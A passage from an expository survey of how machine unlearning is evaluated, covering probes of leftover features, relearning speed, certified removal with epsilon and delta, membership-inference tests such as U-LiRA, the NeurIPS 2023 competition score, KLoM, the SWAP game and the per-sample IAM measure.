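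A model can also score better than a retrained model would, as it can on label agreement. Suppose half of all retrained models give *cat* a confidence of 0.45 and the other half 0.65. Two retrained models picked at random differ by 0.2 half the time, so their expected squared difference is 0.02. A model that always outputs the average, 0.55, differs from every retrained model by 0.1, so its squared difference is only 0.01.

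The unlearning method adds randomness of its own. In the *SUPREME* experiments on celebrity photographs, one method changed the labels of a small random forget set and trained the model on the new labels. The unlearned model's accuracy on that set averaged 49 percentage points below the retrained model's, with a standard deviation of 34 points over ten seeds, so a single run could easily have shown a gap of 15 points or 80. The random choice of the forget set contributed to this spread.

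Goel and colleagues raise a more basic objection to measuring distance from one retrained model. An untrained network with random weights contains no information about the forget set, yet its outputs are far from the retrained model's. A large distance therefore doesn't prove that a trace remains, because it may come from damage or from a different but legitimate way of training on the retain set.

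Zero Retrain Forgetting, a measure that Cosma and Finke describe, uses a random network as its reference. It calculates the JS divergence between that network's outputs and the unlearned model's on the forget set. This avoids retraining but changes the target, because a retrained model would still recognise an ordinary cat photograph, unlike a random network.

### Information inside the network

A neural network processes an input in layers. The second-to-last layer produces a list of numbers, called the input's features or representation, and the last layer computes the confidences from them. An unlearning method could make the outputs match a retrained model's by changing only the last layer, leaving the earlier layers as they were.

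Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, tested for this in classifiers that had unlearned a whole class. They kept each unlearned network's features fixed and trained a new last layer, a linear probe, on all the data, including the forgotten class. The probe's accuracy shows how easily the features still separate that class from the others. The table gives the results for networks that had unlearned one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, measured on test images of that class.

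| Model | Accuracy of its own outputs | Accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.98% | 94.02% |
| Retrained | 0.00% | 77.35% |
| SalUn | 0.00% | 92.57% |
| Random relabelling | 0.00% | 92.49% |
| SCRUB | 0.00% | 74.79% |
| NegGrad+ | 0.00% | 67.09% |

All four unlearned models match the retrained model's 0% accuracy on the removed class, but the probe recovers most of the lost accuracy. Gao and colleagues conclude that many methods only suppress the output.

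Only probe accuracy above the retrained model's score suggests incomplete removal. The retrained model has never seen the removed class, but the probe still reaches 77.35% because features learned from other classes help to recognise it. SalUn and random relabelling exceed this score by about 15 percentage points, while SCRUB and NegGrad+ are below it. On CIFAR-100, with one class removed, the retrained model's probe accuracy was 85.20%, higher than the original model's 75.00% and SalUn's 77.80%, so that result gives no sign of leftover information. With ten classes removed, SalUn was again above the retrained model, at 72.66% against 60.94%.

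Gao and colleagues argue more directly that outputs can mislead. They applied the same unlearning methods to only the last layer, which left the features exactly as they were in the original model. On CIFAR-10, random relabelling of one class again reduced accuracy on that class to 0%, and accuracy on the other classes was 93.39%, slightly higher than when the method changed the whole network. These two accuracies are therefore not enough to tell whether unlearning has changed the features.

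Gao and colleagues also propose their own methods, and treat lower probe accuracy as better even when it falls below the retrained model's. One of these methods reaches 31.16% on CIFAR-10, 46 points below the retrained model. If the aim is to reproduce the retrained model, that shortfall is also an error.

#### RULER

Cosma and Finke looked for traces of individual records instead of whole classes. RULER, their set of measures, compares the features that two models compute for the same record. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Let sim(U, R) be this similarity between the unlearned and retrained models for a given record, and let O stand for the original model. Three of the measures require retraining:

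- M₁ is the average of sim(U, R) over the forget set.
- M₂ is M₁ minus the median of sim(U, R) over the retain set.
- M₃ is the average of sim(U, R) − sim(O, R) over the forget set.

M₁ has no fixed target, because even successful unlearning rarely gives a similarity of exactly 1. M₂ uses the retained records as a baseline. It is negative when the unlearned model's features match the retrained model's less well on forgotten records than on retained ones. M₃ measures whether unlearning has moved the features of the forgotten records towards those of the retrained model or away from them.

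These comparisons only work if the two models' features are in the same order. Two networks with different starting weights can store the same information in different feature positions, so their cosine similarity can be low even if they trained on identical data. Cosma and Finke therefore gave each original model and its retrained counterpart the same seed. They also trained on all records at every step instead of in small batches, which removed the randomness of batch order.

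They tested four unlearning methods on ten tabular data sets, such as income and medical records, with ten seeds each and forget sets of 1%, 5% and 10%. On average, all the methods passed the usual checks. A simple membership inference attack was right about half the time, and accuracy on other data held up. But M₂ was negative in all 12 combinations of method and forget-set size, and statistically significant in ten. M₃ was also negative, so by this measure the original model was closer to the retrained one than the unlearned models were. However, M₃ does not correct for changes to the retained records, so the cause may be general drift during unlearning.

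The values of M₂ are very small, between −0.0008 and −0.0047, and they depend on the choice of baseline. M₂ subtracts a median from a mean, which can produce a negative value even when there is no trace. If the forgotten and retained records both had similarities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.94, the mean would be 0.98 and the median 0.99, so M₂ would be −0.01 for two identical groups. Cosma and Finke report that the retained records have a long lower tail like this. When they used the mean for both groups, only three of the 12 results remained significant and five changed sign.

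As a control, Cosma and Finke calculated M₂ for pairs of retrained models and found values centred on zero. But the models in each pair had different seeds, so this control does not show what M₂ would be after successful unlearning with a shared seed. When they trained in small batches, as developers normally do, M₂ became positive for three of the four methods and was indistinguishable from zero for the fourth. RULER therefore provides only weak evidence of leftover traces in these experiments. Cosma and Finke also say they found no way for someone who sees only a classifier's outputs to exploit the differences. They see more risk where a company gives outsiders access to the features.

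The fourth measure, M₄, needs no retrained model. For each forgotten record, it finds the most similar retained record and ranks that similarity against the corresponding similarities for retained records. A typical record scores 0.5. In a network that classified gender from photographs of faces, forget sets containing every photograph of certain people scored between 0.73 and 0.94 before unlearning, and none of the tested methods brought the score to 0.5. On the tabular data, though, retrained models had about the same scores as unlearned ones, so a score other than 0.5 can reflect the data rather than a failure to unlearn.

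### How quickly a model relearns

Another way to look for hidden information is to train the unlearned model on the forget set again. If it recovers unusually fast, it may have kept something useful. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* turns this idea into a score. If e₀, e₁, …, e_K are the errors on the forget set after 0, 1, …, K steps of relearning, and e* is the lowest error that training on that set can reach, then

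delay = (e₀ − e*) + (e₁ − e*) + … + (e_K − e*).

Suppose two models both start with an error of 0.6 and can reach zero. One has successive errors of 0.6, 0.2, 0 and 0, which sum to a delay of 0.8. The other has errors of 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which sum to a delay of 1.2. The first model recovers sooner, even though both start with equally bad predictions.

The paper aims for the longest possible relearning delay, which is reasonable when the goal is to stop a model from regaining a harmful skill. Completeness instead requires matching the retrained model's delay. A retrained model often labels an ordinary forgotten photograph correctly from the start, so it has little to relearn. A long delay on such a photograph would mean that unlearning had damaged the model.

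Goel and colleagues add that relearning times are hard to compare across methods. The usual measure counts passes through the data until the error falls below a chosen threshold, and that count depends on the learning rate and on how low the model's error can get. Fast relearning is also ambiguous, like a high probe score, because features learned from the retain set can make the forgotten data easy to learn even for a model that has never seen it.

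### Comparing the model before and after removal

Even if an unlearned model matched a retrained one in every respect, someone who had also seen the original model could still learn about the deleted data. In the one-word spam filter, exact unlearning lowers the confidence for emails with "prize" from 8/10 to 7/9. An observer who knows that the company deleted one email can tell from the drop that it contained "prize" and was marked as spam. Deleting a legitimate email with "prize" would have raised the confidence to 8/9. The observer can also work out the original counts, since only 8 spam and 2 legitimate emails with "prize" fit both fractions.

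*When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) describes a membership inference attack based on this comparison. The attacker submits the same sample to the original and unlearned models and uses the differences between their confidences to judge whether the sample had been deleted. In experiments on five data sets, the attack often did better than an ordinary membership inference attack on the original model, especially when that model generalised well. Ordinary attacks are less effective on such models because the models' outputs are similar for training samples and new samples. The attack also worked when the owner deleted several samples at once, or added some samples while deleting others.

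Cao and Yang had already described a similar danger, but for added data. They cite an attack on LibraryThing, a website for cataloguing books, that compared a user's recommendations before and after a purchase. From these lists and the similarities between books, an attacker could infer six purchases per user with 90% accuracy, for over a million users.

In *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026), Kaplan, Kohen and colleagues argue that perfect retraining does not guarantee privacy, because it determines what a system outputs after a deletion but does not limit what the whole series of outputs reveals. In one of their examples, a system publishes the number of records it holds at six points in time. When two records are added and later deleted, the counts are 1, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1. If those two records had never existed, every count would be 1. From the fifth point on, the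 system behaves as if it had never held the deleted records, but anyone who saw the earlier counts knows that it did.

Deletions can also expose the data of people who never requested deletion. Kaplan and colleagues cite a proof by Cohen and others that a system can carry out a certain task privately if nobody deletes anything, but that after a few deletions with perfect retraining, an attacker can reconstruct almost all of the remaining data.

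Kaplan and colleagues propose two requirements for a system. The first, retroactivity, means that after a deletion the system's answers follow the same distribution as if the data had never been included. The second, differential privacy, means that the probabilities of the entire series of outputs hardly change if any single update, whether it adds or deletes data, is inserted or left out. Retroactivity alone is easy to achieve by recomputing everything after each change, but privacy is harder because it requires some error in the answers.

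For sums and counts, the two requirements are compatible. One of Kaplan and colleagues' constructions adds random noise to every published total. It draws the noise without using the data, so the noise contains no trace of a deleted record. The noise also grows slowly, since a total published at any of a million time steps contains at most about 21 noise terms. But Kaplan and colleagues prove that when counting the different values in a data set, meeting both requirements forces large errors even on the easiest data, where privacy alone would allow small ones. Their constructions cover statistics, histograms and clustering, not the training of neural networks. *Game-Theoretic Machine Unlearning* (2024) notes that training a model with differential privacy weakens the before-and-after attack but also reduces the model's performance.

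## How can an unlearned model be compared with many retrained models?

Retroactivity, the first of Kaplan and colleagues' two requirements, concerns the distribution of a system's answers, not any single answer. Since 2019, researchers have defined unlearning similarly, by whether anyone could distinguish the models an unlearning method produces from retrained models.

### From equal distributions to ε and δ

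*Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) begins with an email from UK Biobank, a large collection of genetic and medical records, telling researchers that some participants had withdrawn their data. The paper defines exact deletion as producing the same distribution of models as retraining without the deleted sample, for every data set and every deleted sample. The "model" can include stored intermediate results, so a leftover count in the spam filter could make the distributions differ even if no label changed.

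Ginart and colleagues developed two methods for exact deletion from k-means models. One rounds the group centres to a grid at every step and saves them. When a deletion request arrives, it retrains only if removing the point would have changed any rounded centre, or if the point was one of the starting centres, as the deleted 0 was in the earlier k-means example. On six data sets, the two methods were on average over 100 times as fast as retraining a standard k-means model after each deletion.

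According to Mercuri and colleagues, the appendix of the same paper was also the first to propose approximate unlearning. Its definition limits how much more often the deletion operation may return a given kind of model than retraining would. The limit applies in one direction only, so retraining may still yield models that deletion never returns, and an observer who saw such a model would know the owner had retrained.

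Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, set a limit in both directions. A removal method M provides ε-certified removal if

e^(−ε) ≤ Pr[M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T] / Pr[A(D∖x) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε.

- A is the training procedure, D the training data and x the sample to remove.
- M starts from the original model A(D) and returns the unlearned model.
- T is any set of possible models, such as all models that label a certain photograph correctly.
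- ε is a number that limits how far the ratio of the two probabilities may be from 1.

The inequality must hold for every T, every D and every x. With ε = 0, the two distributions are identical. With ε = 0.1, no set of models may be more than about 10.5% more likely under one procedure than under the other.

The ratio has no upper limit if unlearning occasionally produces a model that retraining never would, however rarely this happens. Guo and colleagues therefore also define (ε, δ)-certified removal, which adds a small allowance δ:

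Pr[unlearned model ∈ T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model ∈ T] + δ,

and the same with the two models exchanged. Roughly, δ is the probability that the stricter guarantee fails.

The definition takes its form from differential privacy, and it limits how well any attacker can tell an unlearned model from a retrained one. Suppose an attacker receives one model that is equally likely to be either. If δ is zero, the attacker can guess which it is with accuracy at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). This limit is 50% for ε = 0, 52.5% for ε = 0.1 and 73% for ε = 1.

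### Why retraining noise no longer distorts the result

Retraining noise affects both distributions, so it does not count against the unlearning method. The earlier input that 60% of retrained models classify correctly shows how this comparison differs from prediction agreement. The last column gives the smallest ε that fits these percentages when δ is zero.

| Model compared with retrained models | How often it is right | Expected agreement | Smallest possible ε |
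|---|---|---|---|
| Another retrained model | 60% | 52% | 0 |
| Original, correctly labelled forget set | 90% | 58% | 1.39 |
| Model that is always right | 100% | 60% | no finite value |
| Original, mislabelled forget set | 10% | 42% | 1.79 |

The original model in the second row differs most from retrained models in how often it is wrong. It is wrong 10% of the time and they are wrong 40% of the time, a factor of four, so ε is ln 4, or about 1.39. Unlike agreement, ε therefore ranks this model below a second retrained model. The model that is always right has no finite ε, because retrained models are sometimes wrong.

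These values are only lower limits, since another set T might reveal a larger difference. Guo and colleagues also explain why closeness in weights cannot replace the definition. Suppose the word "heirloom" occurs in a single training email. A linear filter whose weights start at zero gives the word a nonzero weight only if it trained on that email. If an unlearning method reduces the weight to 0.0001, the filter is very close to a retrained one, but anyone who reads the weight can tell that the email was in the training data.

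Mercuri and colleagues restate Guo and colleagues' definition in a weaker form that considers only the prediction for a single input. Suppose half of all retrained models label two photographs correctly and the other half get both wrong. An unlearning method might produce models that always get exactly one of the two right, with each photograph labeled correctly half the time. For each photograph separately, the retrained and unlearned models' predictions have the same distribution and ε is 0, but an observer who looked at both answers could identify the unlearned models every time. Tests that examine one sample at a time also miss this difference.

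### Models with proven guarantees

Guo and colleagues proved certified removal for regularised linear models with a convex error function, such as logistic regression. This function has a single lowest point, which retraining would find. To remove a sample, their method moves the weights close to that point with one Newton step, a correction calculated from the slope and curvature of the error. The small remaining difference could still reveal the sample, so they hide it by adding a random term to the error function when they first train the model. Each removal uses up part of a budget for this difference, and the owner retrains when the budget runs out. In least-squares regression the Newton step is exact, so ε is 0 without added noise.

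The guarantee can cover part of a neural network. In one experiment, Guo and colleagues took image features from a network trained on public photographs and trained only a linear classifier on the private data. A removal took 0.48 seconds, while retraining took 124 seconds. The classifier could handle over 10,000 removals at ε = 1 before retraining, but its accuracy was 83.3% instead of 88.6%. If the features also come from private data, the owner can train the feature network with differential privacy, and the total ε and δ are the sums of the values for the two parts.

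Differential privacy alone is also sufficient for unlearning, because if no single sample can noticeably change the distribution of trained models, the owner can leave the model as it is after a deletion request. But accuracy can fall sharply. In a test with photographs of house numbers, a fully private network was 22.7% accurate at ε of about 0.1, while a network with privately trained features and a linear layer that supports data removal reached 71.2%.

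Guo and colleagues say their method does not support models with non-convex error functions, which include ordinary neural networks. *Forget Unlearning* (2022) covers both convex and non-convex errors, but only for models trained by gradient descent with added noise. According to *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024), the only methods with proven guarantees for large neural networks tend to reduce accuracy significantly or require major changes to training.

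Some guarantees also assume that people choose what to delete without having seen the model. Mercuri and colleagues doubt this, because someone may be more likely to request deletion after learning what the model decided about them. *Forget Unlearning* argues that existing deletion methods are inadequate even if requests don't depend on earlier models. It also argues that if they do, protecting the deleted records requires protecting the privacy of the remaining records too.

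For ordinary neural networks, researchers estimate the difference between the distributions of unlearned and retrained models by experiment. They cannot check every set of models with millions of weights, so they compare the models' outputs for chosen inputs. The distributions differ if an attacker can tell the outputs apart, but a failed attack doesn't show that they match, because the attack may have been too weak.

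### U-LiRA: an attack designed for each sample

Many membership inference attacks on unlearned models apply one rule to all samples, for instance that a confidence above 0.9 means the sample was in the training data. The rule works badly because samples differ. A model may give an ordinary cat photograph a confidence of 0.99 without having seen it, and an odd one only 0.70 after training on it. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, therefore adapted LiRA, an attack by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that makes a separate rule for each sample. Their version, U-LiRA, works as follows:

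1. The evaluator trains many shadow models on data that include the sample and applies the unlearning method to remove it.
2. The evaluator collects a second group of shadow models that never trained on the sample.
3. For each model, the evaluator takes the confidence p in the sample's correct label and converts it to ln(p/(1 − p)), which spreads out values close to 0 and 1.
4. The evaluator fits a normal distribution to each group's values.
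5. For a new model, the evaluator compares how likely its value is under the two distributions.

Suppose the values have a mean of 4 in the unlearned group and 2 in the other, both with a standard deviation of 1. These means correspond to confidences of 0.98 and 0.88, so almost all models in both groups label the sample correctly. A new model with a confidence of 0.97 has a value of 3.5, which is about 2.7 times as likely under the first distribution as under the second. The attack therefore gives a probability of 73% that the model had trained on the sample and then unlearned it.

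Hayes and colleagues trained 256 classifiers, each on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training images. They then ran each unlearning method 40 times on every classifier, with a different forget set of 200 images each time, which gave 10,240 unlearned models per method. They used half of these as shadow models and the rest as targets. For each image, 128 shadow models had unlearned it and 128 had never trained on it.

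U-LiRA was compared with the best of several attacks that apply one rule to all samples. Before unlearning, both attacks were right over 78% of the time. After unlearning with SCRUB or with a method that pushes many weights towards zero, the weaker attack was right less than 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large. For example, if the weaker attack were right 54% of the time, U-LiRA would be right 58 to 62% of the time. Both attacks ranked the unlearning methods in a similar order, so an attack that needs less compute may be enough to choose between methods, but it makes all of them look more complete than they are.

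The average also hid differences between samples. Every method made some forgotten images easier to identify than before unlearning. After NegGrad+, the attack also did better on nearly 70% of the retained images.

Hayes and colleagues ran a smaller test on PaLM 2, a language model from Google. They fine-tuned it 20 times with 300 invented examples and 20 times without them, then unlearned a third of the examples at a time, using two methods. U-LiRA's accuracy never fell below 80% for invented personal details and false answers. For random strings, one method did best after two passes through the data, but by the tenth pass U-LiRA was as accurate as before unlearning, because the model now assigned these strings such a low probability that they stood out again. The comparison therefore detects excessive as well as incomplete removal.

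#### Weaknesses of U-LiRA

The attack assumes that the values follow a normal distribution. An unlearning method may instead produce values with two separate peaks, and Hayes and colleagues found such a case among their images. A normal curve fits these values badly, so the attack performs poorly and the method looks better than it is.

A second weakness depends on how the evaluator chooses the comparison models. Georgiev and colleagues object that an unlearning method could pass U-LiRA by turning every model into a random classifier, which treats forgotten and unseen samples alike. The algorithm in Hayes and colleagues' paper would detect this, because it compares unlearned models with retrained ones. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, however, the models that had never trained on an image had unlearned other images. Damage that unlearning does to all models would then appear in both groups,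 and the test would miss it. Hayes and colleagues did discard failed unlearning runs before the test.

The number of models is also hard to reduce. The 2026 attack by Vahedifar and colleagues used 16 shadow models and did not detect a difference that was visible in plain accuracy. With at most 16 values per group, the standard error of a mean is at least a quarter of the standard deviation, compared with about an eleventh for 128 values. Georgiev and colleagues used a more efficient version of U-LiRA alongside their own measure.

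### The NeurIPS competition: an ε for every sample

In 2023, 1,121 teams submitted unlearning methods to a competition hosted by NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. The original model estimated people's age group from photographs of their faces, and the forget set contained all the photographs of certain people, about 2% of the training data. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes the scoring, which uses an attacker's errors to estimate an ε for each forgotten photograph.

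The attacker sees a model's confidence in the photograph's correct label, on the same converted scale as in U-LiRA, and must decide whether the model is unlearned or retrained. Let the false positive rate (FPR) be the share of unlearned models that the attacker takes for retrained, and the false negative rate (FNR) the share of retrained models taken for unlearned. If the method satisfies the definition for ε and δ, every attacker's errors must obey

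FPR + e^ε × FNR ≥ 1 − δ and FNR + e^ε × FPR ≥ 1 − δ.

A small ε therefore means that the attacker cannot make both kinds of error rare. Solving for ε gives the estimate

ε = the larger of ln((1 − δ − FPR)/FNR) and ln((1 − δ − FNR)/FPR).

Suppose δ is zero and an attacker correctly identifies 50% of retrained models but mistakes 5% of unlearned models for retrained ones. The FPR is 0.05 and the FNR is 0.50. The first expression is ln(0.95/0.50) = 0.64 and the second is ln(0.50/0.05) = ln 10 = 2.3, so ε is the larger value, 2.3. Outputs that the attacker classes as "retrained" are ten times as common among retrained models as among unlearned ones. ε reflects this tenfold difference, which the attacker's overall accuracy of 72.5% partly hides.

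Unlike U-LiRA, this attack does not assume a normal distribution. The evaluator tries many rules for each photograph and keeps the one that gives the highest ε. Some rules use one threshold to separate retrained models from unlearned ones. Others use two thresholds and assign the values between them to the group with the narrower distribution. The two-threshold rules were necessary because some methods produce outputs with about the right average but too little variation.

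A photograph's points halve each time ε increases by 0.5, so the photograph in the example would get a sixteenth of the points of one with an ε below 0.5. The final score is the average number of points multiplied by the unlearned models' accuracy relative to retrained models, once for the retain set and once for the test set.

#### Results and cost

During the competition, the organisers ran each submitted method 512 times on a single original model and compared the results with 512 retrained models. They later tested versions of this comparison that took less or more computation. The table shows how many models each version requires to produce 20 estimates of the score from groups of 1,024 models.

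| Version | Original models | Retrained models | Unlearning runs per method |
|---|---|---|---|
| New models for every estimate | 20,480 | 20,480 | 20,480 |
| Repeated sampling from a pool | 8,192 | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| Same originals and retrained models each time | 1,024 | 1,024 | 20,480 |
| One original, same retrained models each time | 1 | 1,024 | 20,480 |

The first three versions gave similar scores and ranked the methods in the same order. The competition's version, which used one original model, gave too low a score to the method that added the least randomness. Triantafillou and colleagues suggest that such a method cannot easily cover the whole range of retrained models from one starting point.

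Several leading entries scored higher than established methods such as SCRUB and SalUn. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that this may be partly because the entrants tuned their methods to this score. The entry that forgot best discarded 99% of the model's weights and lost the most points for accuracy. Methods with similar accuracy gaps on the forget set often had very different forgetting scores, so the accuracy gap was a poor substitute for ε.

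The estimated ε is also unreliable for rare outputs. Suppose three of 512 retrained models and one of 512 unlearned models lie beyond an extreme threshold. The formula gives ln 3, or about 1.1, although two groups from the same distribution could easily differ by that much. Because the evaluator keeps the highest ε from many thresholds, chance pushes the estimate upwards. Comparing two groups of retrained models would show by how much. The estimate can also be too low, because the evaluator discards a threshold if only one of the error rates is zero, and so can miss a real but rare difference. Triantafillou and colleagues chose and scored the thresholds on the same models, but when they tested the effect of this, the ranking of methods stayed the same. The score is therefore more reliable for ranking methods than as an absolute measure of privacy.

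### KLoM: comparing margins point by point

Georgiev and colleagues measure the distance between the two distributions directly, without an attacker. For an input x, they record the margin, which describes how strongly a model favours the correct label over the others. They do this for many retrained and many unlearned models, then calculate

KLoM(x) = KL(margins of retrained models, margins of unlearned models).

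KLoM stands for "KL divergence of margins". It compares how the margin varies across two groups of models, not how two single models divide their confidence among labels. If both groups' margins follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means that differ by d, KLoM equals d²/(2σ²). In the U-LiRA example, the means differ by 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so KLoM is 2.

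KLoM also depends on differences in spread. If the means are equal but the standard deviation is 1 for retrained models and 0.5 for unlearned ones, KLoM is about 0.81. A method that always reproduced the retrained models' average output could beat a real retrained model on agreement or average distance, but it would score poorly on KLoM. A random classifier would also score poorly, because its margins are very different from those of retrained models.

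Georgiev and colleagues used 100 unlearned and 100 retrained models for each comparison, on CIFAR-10 and on a 17-class subset of ImageNet. They calculated KLoM separately for the forgotten, retained and new images, and reported the average and the 95th percentile, which is the distance that the worst 5% of images exceed. They also included the unchanged original model as a control, and several earlier methods did worse overall than this control.

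Georgiev and colleagues attribute these failures to the lack of a target for each forgotten sample. Many methods make the model worse on these samples without an estimate of how badly a retrained model would do on them. With SCRUB, different images reached the right level at different times and then overshot it. Their method first estimates how much each training sample contributes to a given output, subtracts the forget set's contributions from the original model's output, and trains the model to match the result. Its KLoM values were close to those of full retraining. But estimating the contributions required between 1,000 and 40,000 retrained models in the CIFAR-10 experiment that measured compute. They don't count this in the compute needed to run the method because it is done only once.

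KLoM does not require choosing an attack, but it still depends on which model output is compared. Two groups of models can have the same margins and still divide the remaining confidence differently among the wrong labels. A hundred models per group are also too few to measure rare outcomes reliably. If a trace appears in one run out of 200, all 100 unlearned models would lack it about 61% of the time.

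Evaluators can also choose the reference models. Georgiev and colleagues normally use models retrained by the original procedure, but they argue that the reference could be any useful distribution of models that does not depend on the forget set, including models trained in another way. Matching such a reference is enough for someone who wants their data to have no effect, but it no longer tests whether unlearning gives the same result as the original training procedure without the forget set.

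### A game in which perfect retraining scores zero

Membership inference attacks sometimes flag forgotten samples as training data even when the model was retrained without them. Tu, Hu and Ma (2024) correct for this in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* with a game modelled on those cryptographers use to define security.

The game begins with a random split of the data into a retain set, a forget set and a test set, with the last two of equal size. One player, the challenger, trains a model on the retain and forget sets and then unlearns the forget set. The other player, the adversary, receives the unlearned model and samples that come either all from the forget set or all from the test set, and has to guess which. The adversary's advantage is

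| Pr[answers "test" when the samples are forgotten] − Pr[answers "test" when they are test samples] |,

where each probability is an average over all possible splits. The quality of an unlearning method is 1 minus the largest advantage that any efficient adversary can achieve.

Tu and colleagues prove that every adversary has an advantage of zero against retraining. Each split has a mirror split in which the forget and test sets are swapped. Both splits have the same retain set, so retraining produces the same distribution of models, and any gain the adversary makes on one split is cancelled by an equal loss on the other.

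For example, suppose that models always make confident predictions on photograph A, but do so on photograph B only if they trained on it. Suppose also that the adversary answers "forgotten" whenever the model's prediction is confident.

| Model | Forget set | Test set | Answer for forgotten photograph | Answer for test photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | A | B | forgotten | test |
| Retrained | B | A | test | forgotten |
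| Not unlearned at all | A | B | forgotten | test |
| Not unlearned at all | B | A | forgotten | forgotten |

In the first row, the adversary appears to succeed against a retrained model, so an evaluator who used only that split would wrongly conclude that retraining leaks information. Over both splits, the adversary answers "forgotten" half the time for each kind of photograph, so its advantage is zero. If the owner has unlearned nothing, the adversary answers "forgotten" every time for forgotten photographs and half the time for test photographs, so its advantage is 0.5.

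An exact calculation would need a model for every split. With only 20 samples, ten retained and five in each of the other two sets, there are 46,558,512 splits. Tu and colleagues therefore propose the SWAP test, which uses two splits that are mirror images of each other. One run needs as few as two original models and two unlearned ones, and no retrained model, because the retrained model's score is known from theory. In their experiments, the results were consistent when they changed the random seed or data set size, so they suggest that developers could test a method on a small scale first.

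Evaluators cannot calculate the largest advantage over all adversaries, so they use the best attacks they have. A stronger attack could always lower a method's quality score. The game also does not compare the unlearned model with a retrained one. A method that turned every model into a random classifier would treat forgotten and test samples the same way and score a perfect 1. Tu and colleagues treat usefulness as a separate criterion, and evaluators who use the game need to measure it too.

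### Rating a method and rating one model

All four measures describe how an unlearning method behaves over many runs, but a company that receives a deletion request has one original model and will deploy one unlearned model. For one CIFAR-10 image, Hayes and colleagues made 100 unlearned models that differed only in the order of the training data. On average, U-LiRA gave a probability of over 90% that a model had trained on the image, so the method had clearly failed to remove it. Yet the attack classified ten of the 100 models as never having trained on the image, and the company could have deployed one of those ten or one of the other 90.

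A retrained model can also, by chance, be unusually confident about a removed photograph. If a single model's output falls where the two distributions overlap, that model could have been trained with or without the photograph.

A proven guarantee limits the company's risk in advance. Suppose 1% of retrained models would give a removed photograph a confidence above 0.999. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, at most about 2.7% of unlearned models could do so. But once the company has its model, it cannot tell from the guarantee whether that model is one of them.

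The company's situation is closest to the version of the competition that needs the least compute, with one original model and many unlearning runs. That version is biased, because random peculiarities of the original model may survive in all the unlearned models and make them easy to tell from retrained ones, even if nothing remains of the forget set. Starting from many original models removes this bias, but the company never had most of those models.

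Most of these evaluations are also difficult to run because they need many times the computation of a single retraining. A developer could evaluate a method once and rely on the result for later requests, but Triantafillou and colleagues point out that this is justified only if the method works equally well on new forget sets and new data. When they applied the competition entries to a data set of handwritten characters with little or no retuning, some still did better than established methods and others did not. Triantafillou and colleagues' definition also applies to one fixed data set and forget set, whereas Guo and colleagues' guarantee covers every data set and every sample. Wang and colleagues designed IAM, their 2025 measure, to judge individual samples in a given unlearned model.

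## How can completeness be measured for a single sample?

Interpolated Approximate Measurement (IAM) scores each training sample for a particular unlearned model. It requires the original model and at least one shadow model, but no retrained model. The score estimates what Wang and colleagues call sample-level completeness, which is how far the unlearned model's behaviour on a sample has moved from that of a model fitted to the sample towards that of a model that never saw it.

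Completeness for a single sample can be measured as 1 − s, where s is a membership score between 0 and 1. The score is 1 when the model is still fully fitted to the sample, and 0 when its response to the sample depends only on what it learned from other data. Successful unlearning therefore gives removed samples a low s and retained samples a high one.

A removed sample with s above 0 is *under-unlearned*, because some of its effect remains. A retained sample with s below 1 is *over-unlearned*, because the method has weakened the model's fit to data it was supposed to keep. One model can have both faults, since the two terms refer to different samples.

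### From confidences to a score

IAM places the unlearned model on a scale between two known models. The original model, which was trained on the sample, is the fitted end, and a shadow model that was not trained on it is the other end. The evaluator trains the shadow model once, on separate data, and can reuse it for all later requests. For CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues set aside 20,000 images for shadow models and trained the original model on the other 30,000.

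For each model, IAM takes the confidence p in the sample's correct label and converts it to a response,

r = −ln(−ln p).

This stretches the scale near 1, where trained and untrained samples are hardest to tell apart. When confidence increases from 0.99 to 0.999, the response rises from 4.60 to 6.91.

Suppose the shadow model gives a removed photograph a confidence of 0.60, the unlearned model 0.90 and the original model 0.99. These confidences convert to responses of about 0.67, 2.25 and 4.60, so the unlearned model is (2.25 − 0.67)/(4.60 − 0.67), or about 40%, of the way from the shadow model to the original. With the raw confidences, it would be about 77% of the way.

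This position is not yet the score because shadow models differ from one another. If another shadow model gave the photograph 0.85, a confidence of 0.90 would hardly be evidence of training. IAM therefore compares the unlearned model with a range of responses at each of several levels between the two ends. With m levels, the response at level i is

rᵢ = [(m − i) × r(shadow) + (i − 1) × r(original)] / (m − 1).

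Level 1 is the shadow model's own response and level m is the original model's. Using several shadow models gives a set of responses at each level, and IAM fits a Gumbel distribution (a bell curve with a longer tail on one side) to their mean and variance. It then calculates qᵢ, the probability that a random response from level i is lower than the unlearned model's. IAM leaves out level m because every shadow model's line ends at the same point there.

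The score is a weighted average:

s = (1 × q₁ + 2 × q₂ + … + (m − 1) × qₘ₋₁) / (1 + 2 + … + (m − 1)).

The first levels get little weight because they are the least informative. A model that had never seen the photograph would still exceed a random shadow response about half the time, so q₁ would often be high by chance.

The table continues the example with five levels, assuming that the shadow models' responses have a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 1.

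| Level | Distance towards original | Mean response | Standard deviation | q | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1 |
| 2 | 25% | 1.65 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 2 |
| 3 | 50% | 2.64 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 3 |
| 4 | 75% | 3.62 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 4 |

The weighted average is 0.32, and the unweighted average is 0.49. With 100 levels, the number Wang and colleagues used, the same photograph scores about 0.17. When there are many levels and the shadow models differ little, the score is close to the square of the position, here 0.4² = 0.16, so a score of 0.17 does not mean that 17% of the sample's effect remains.

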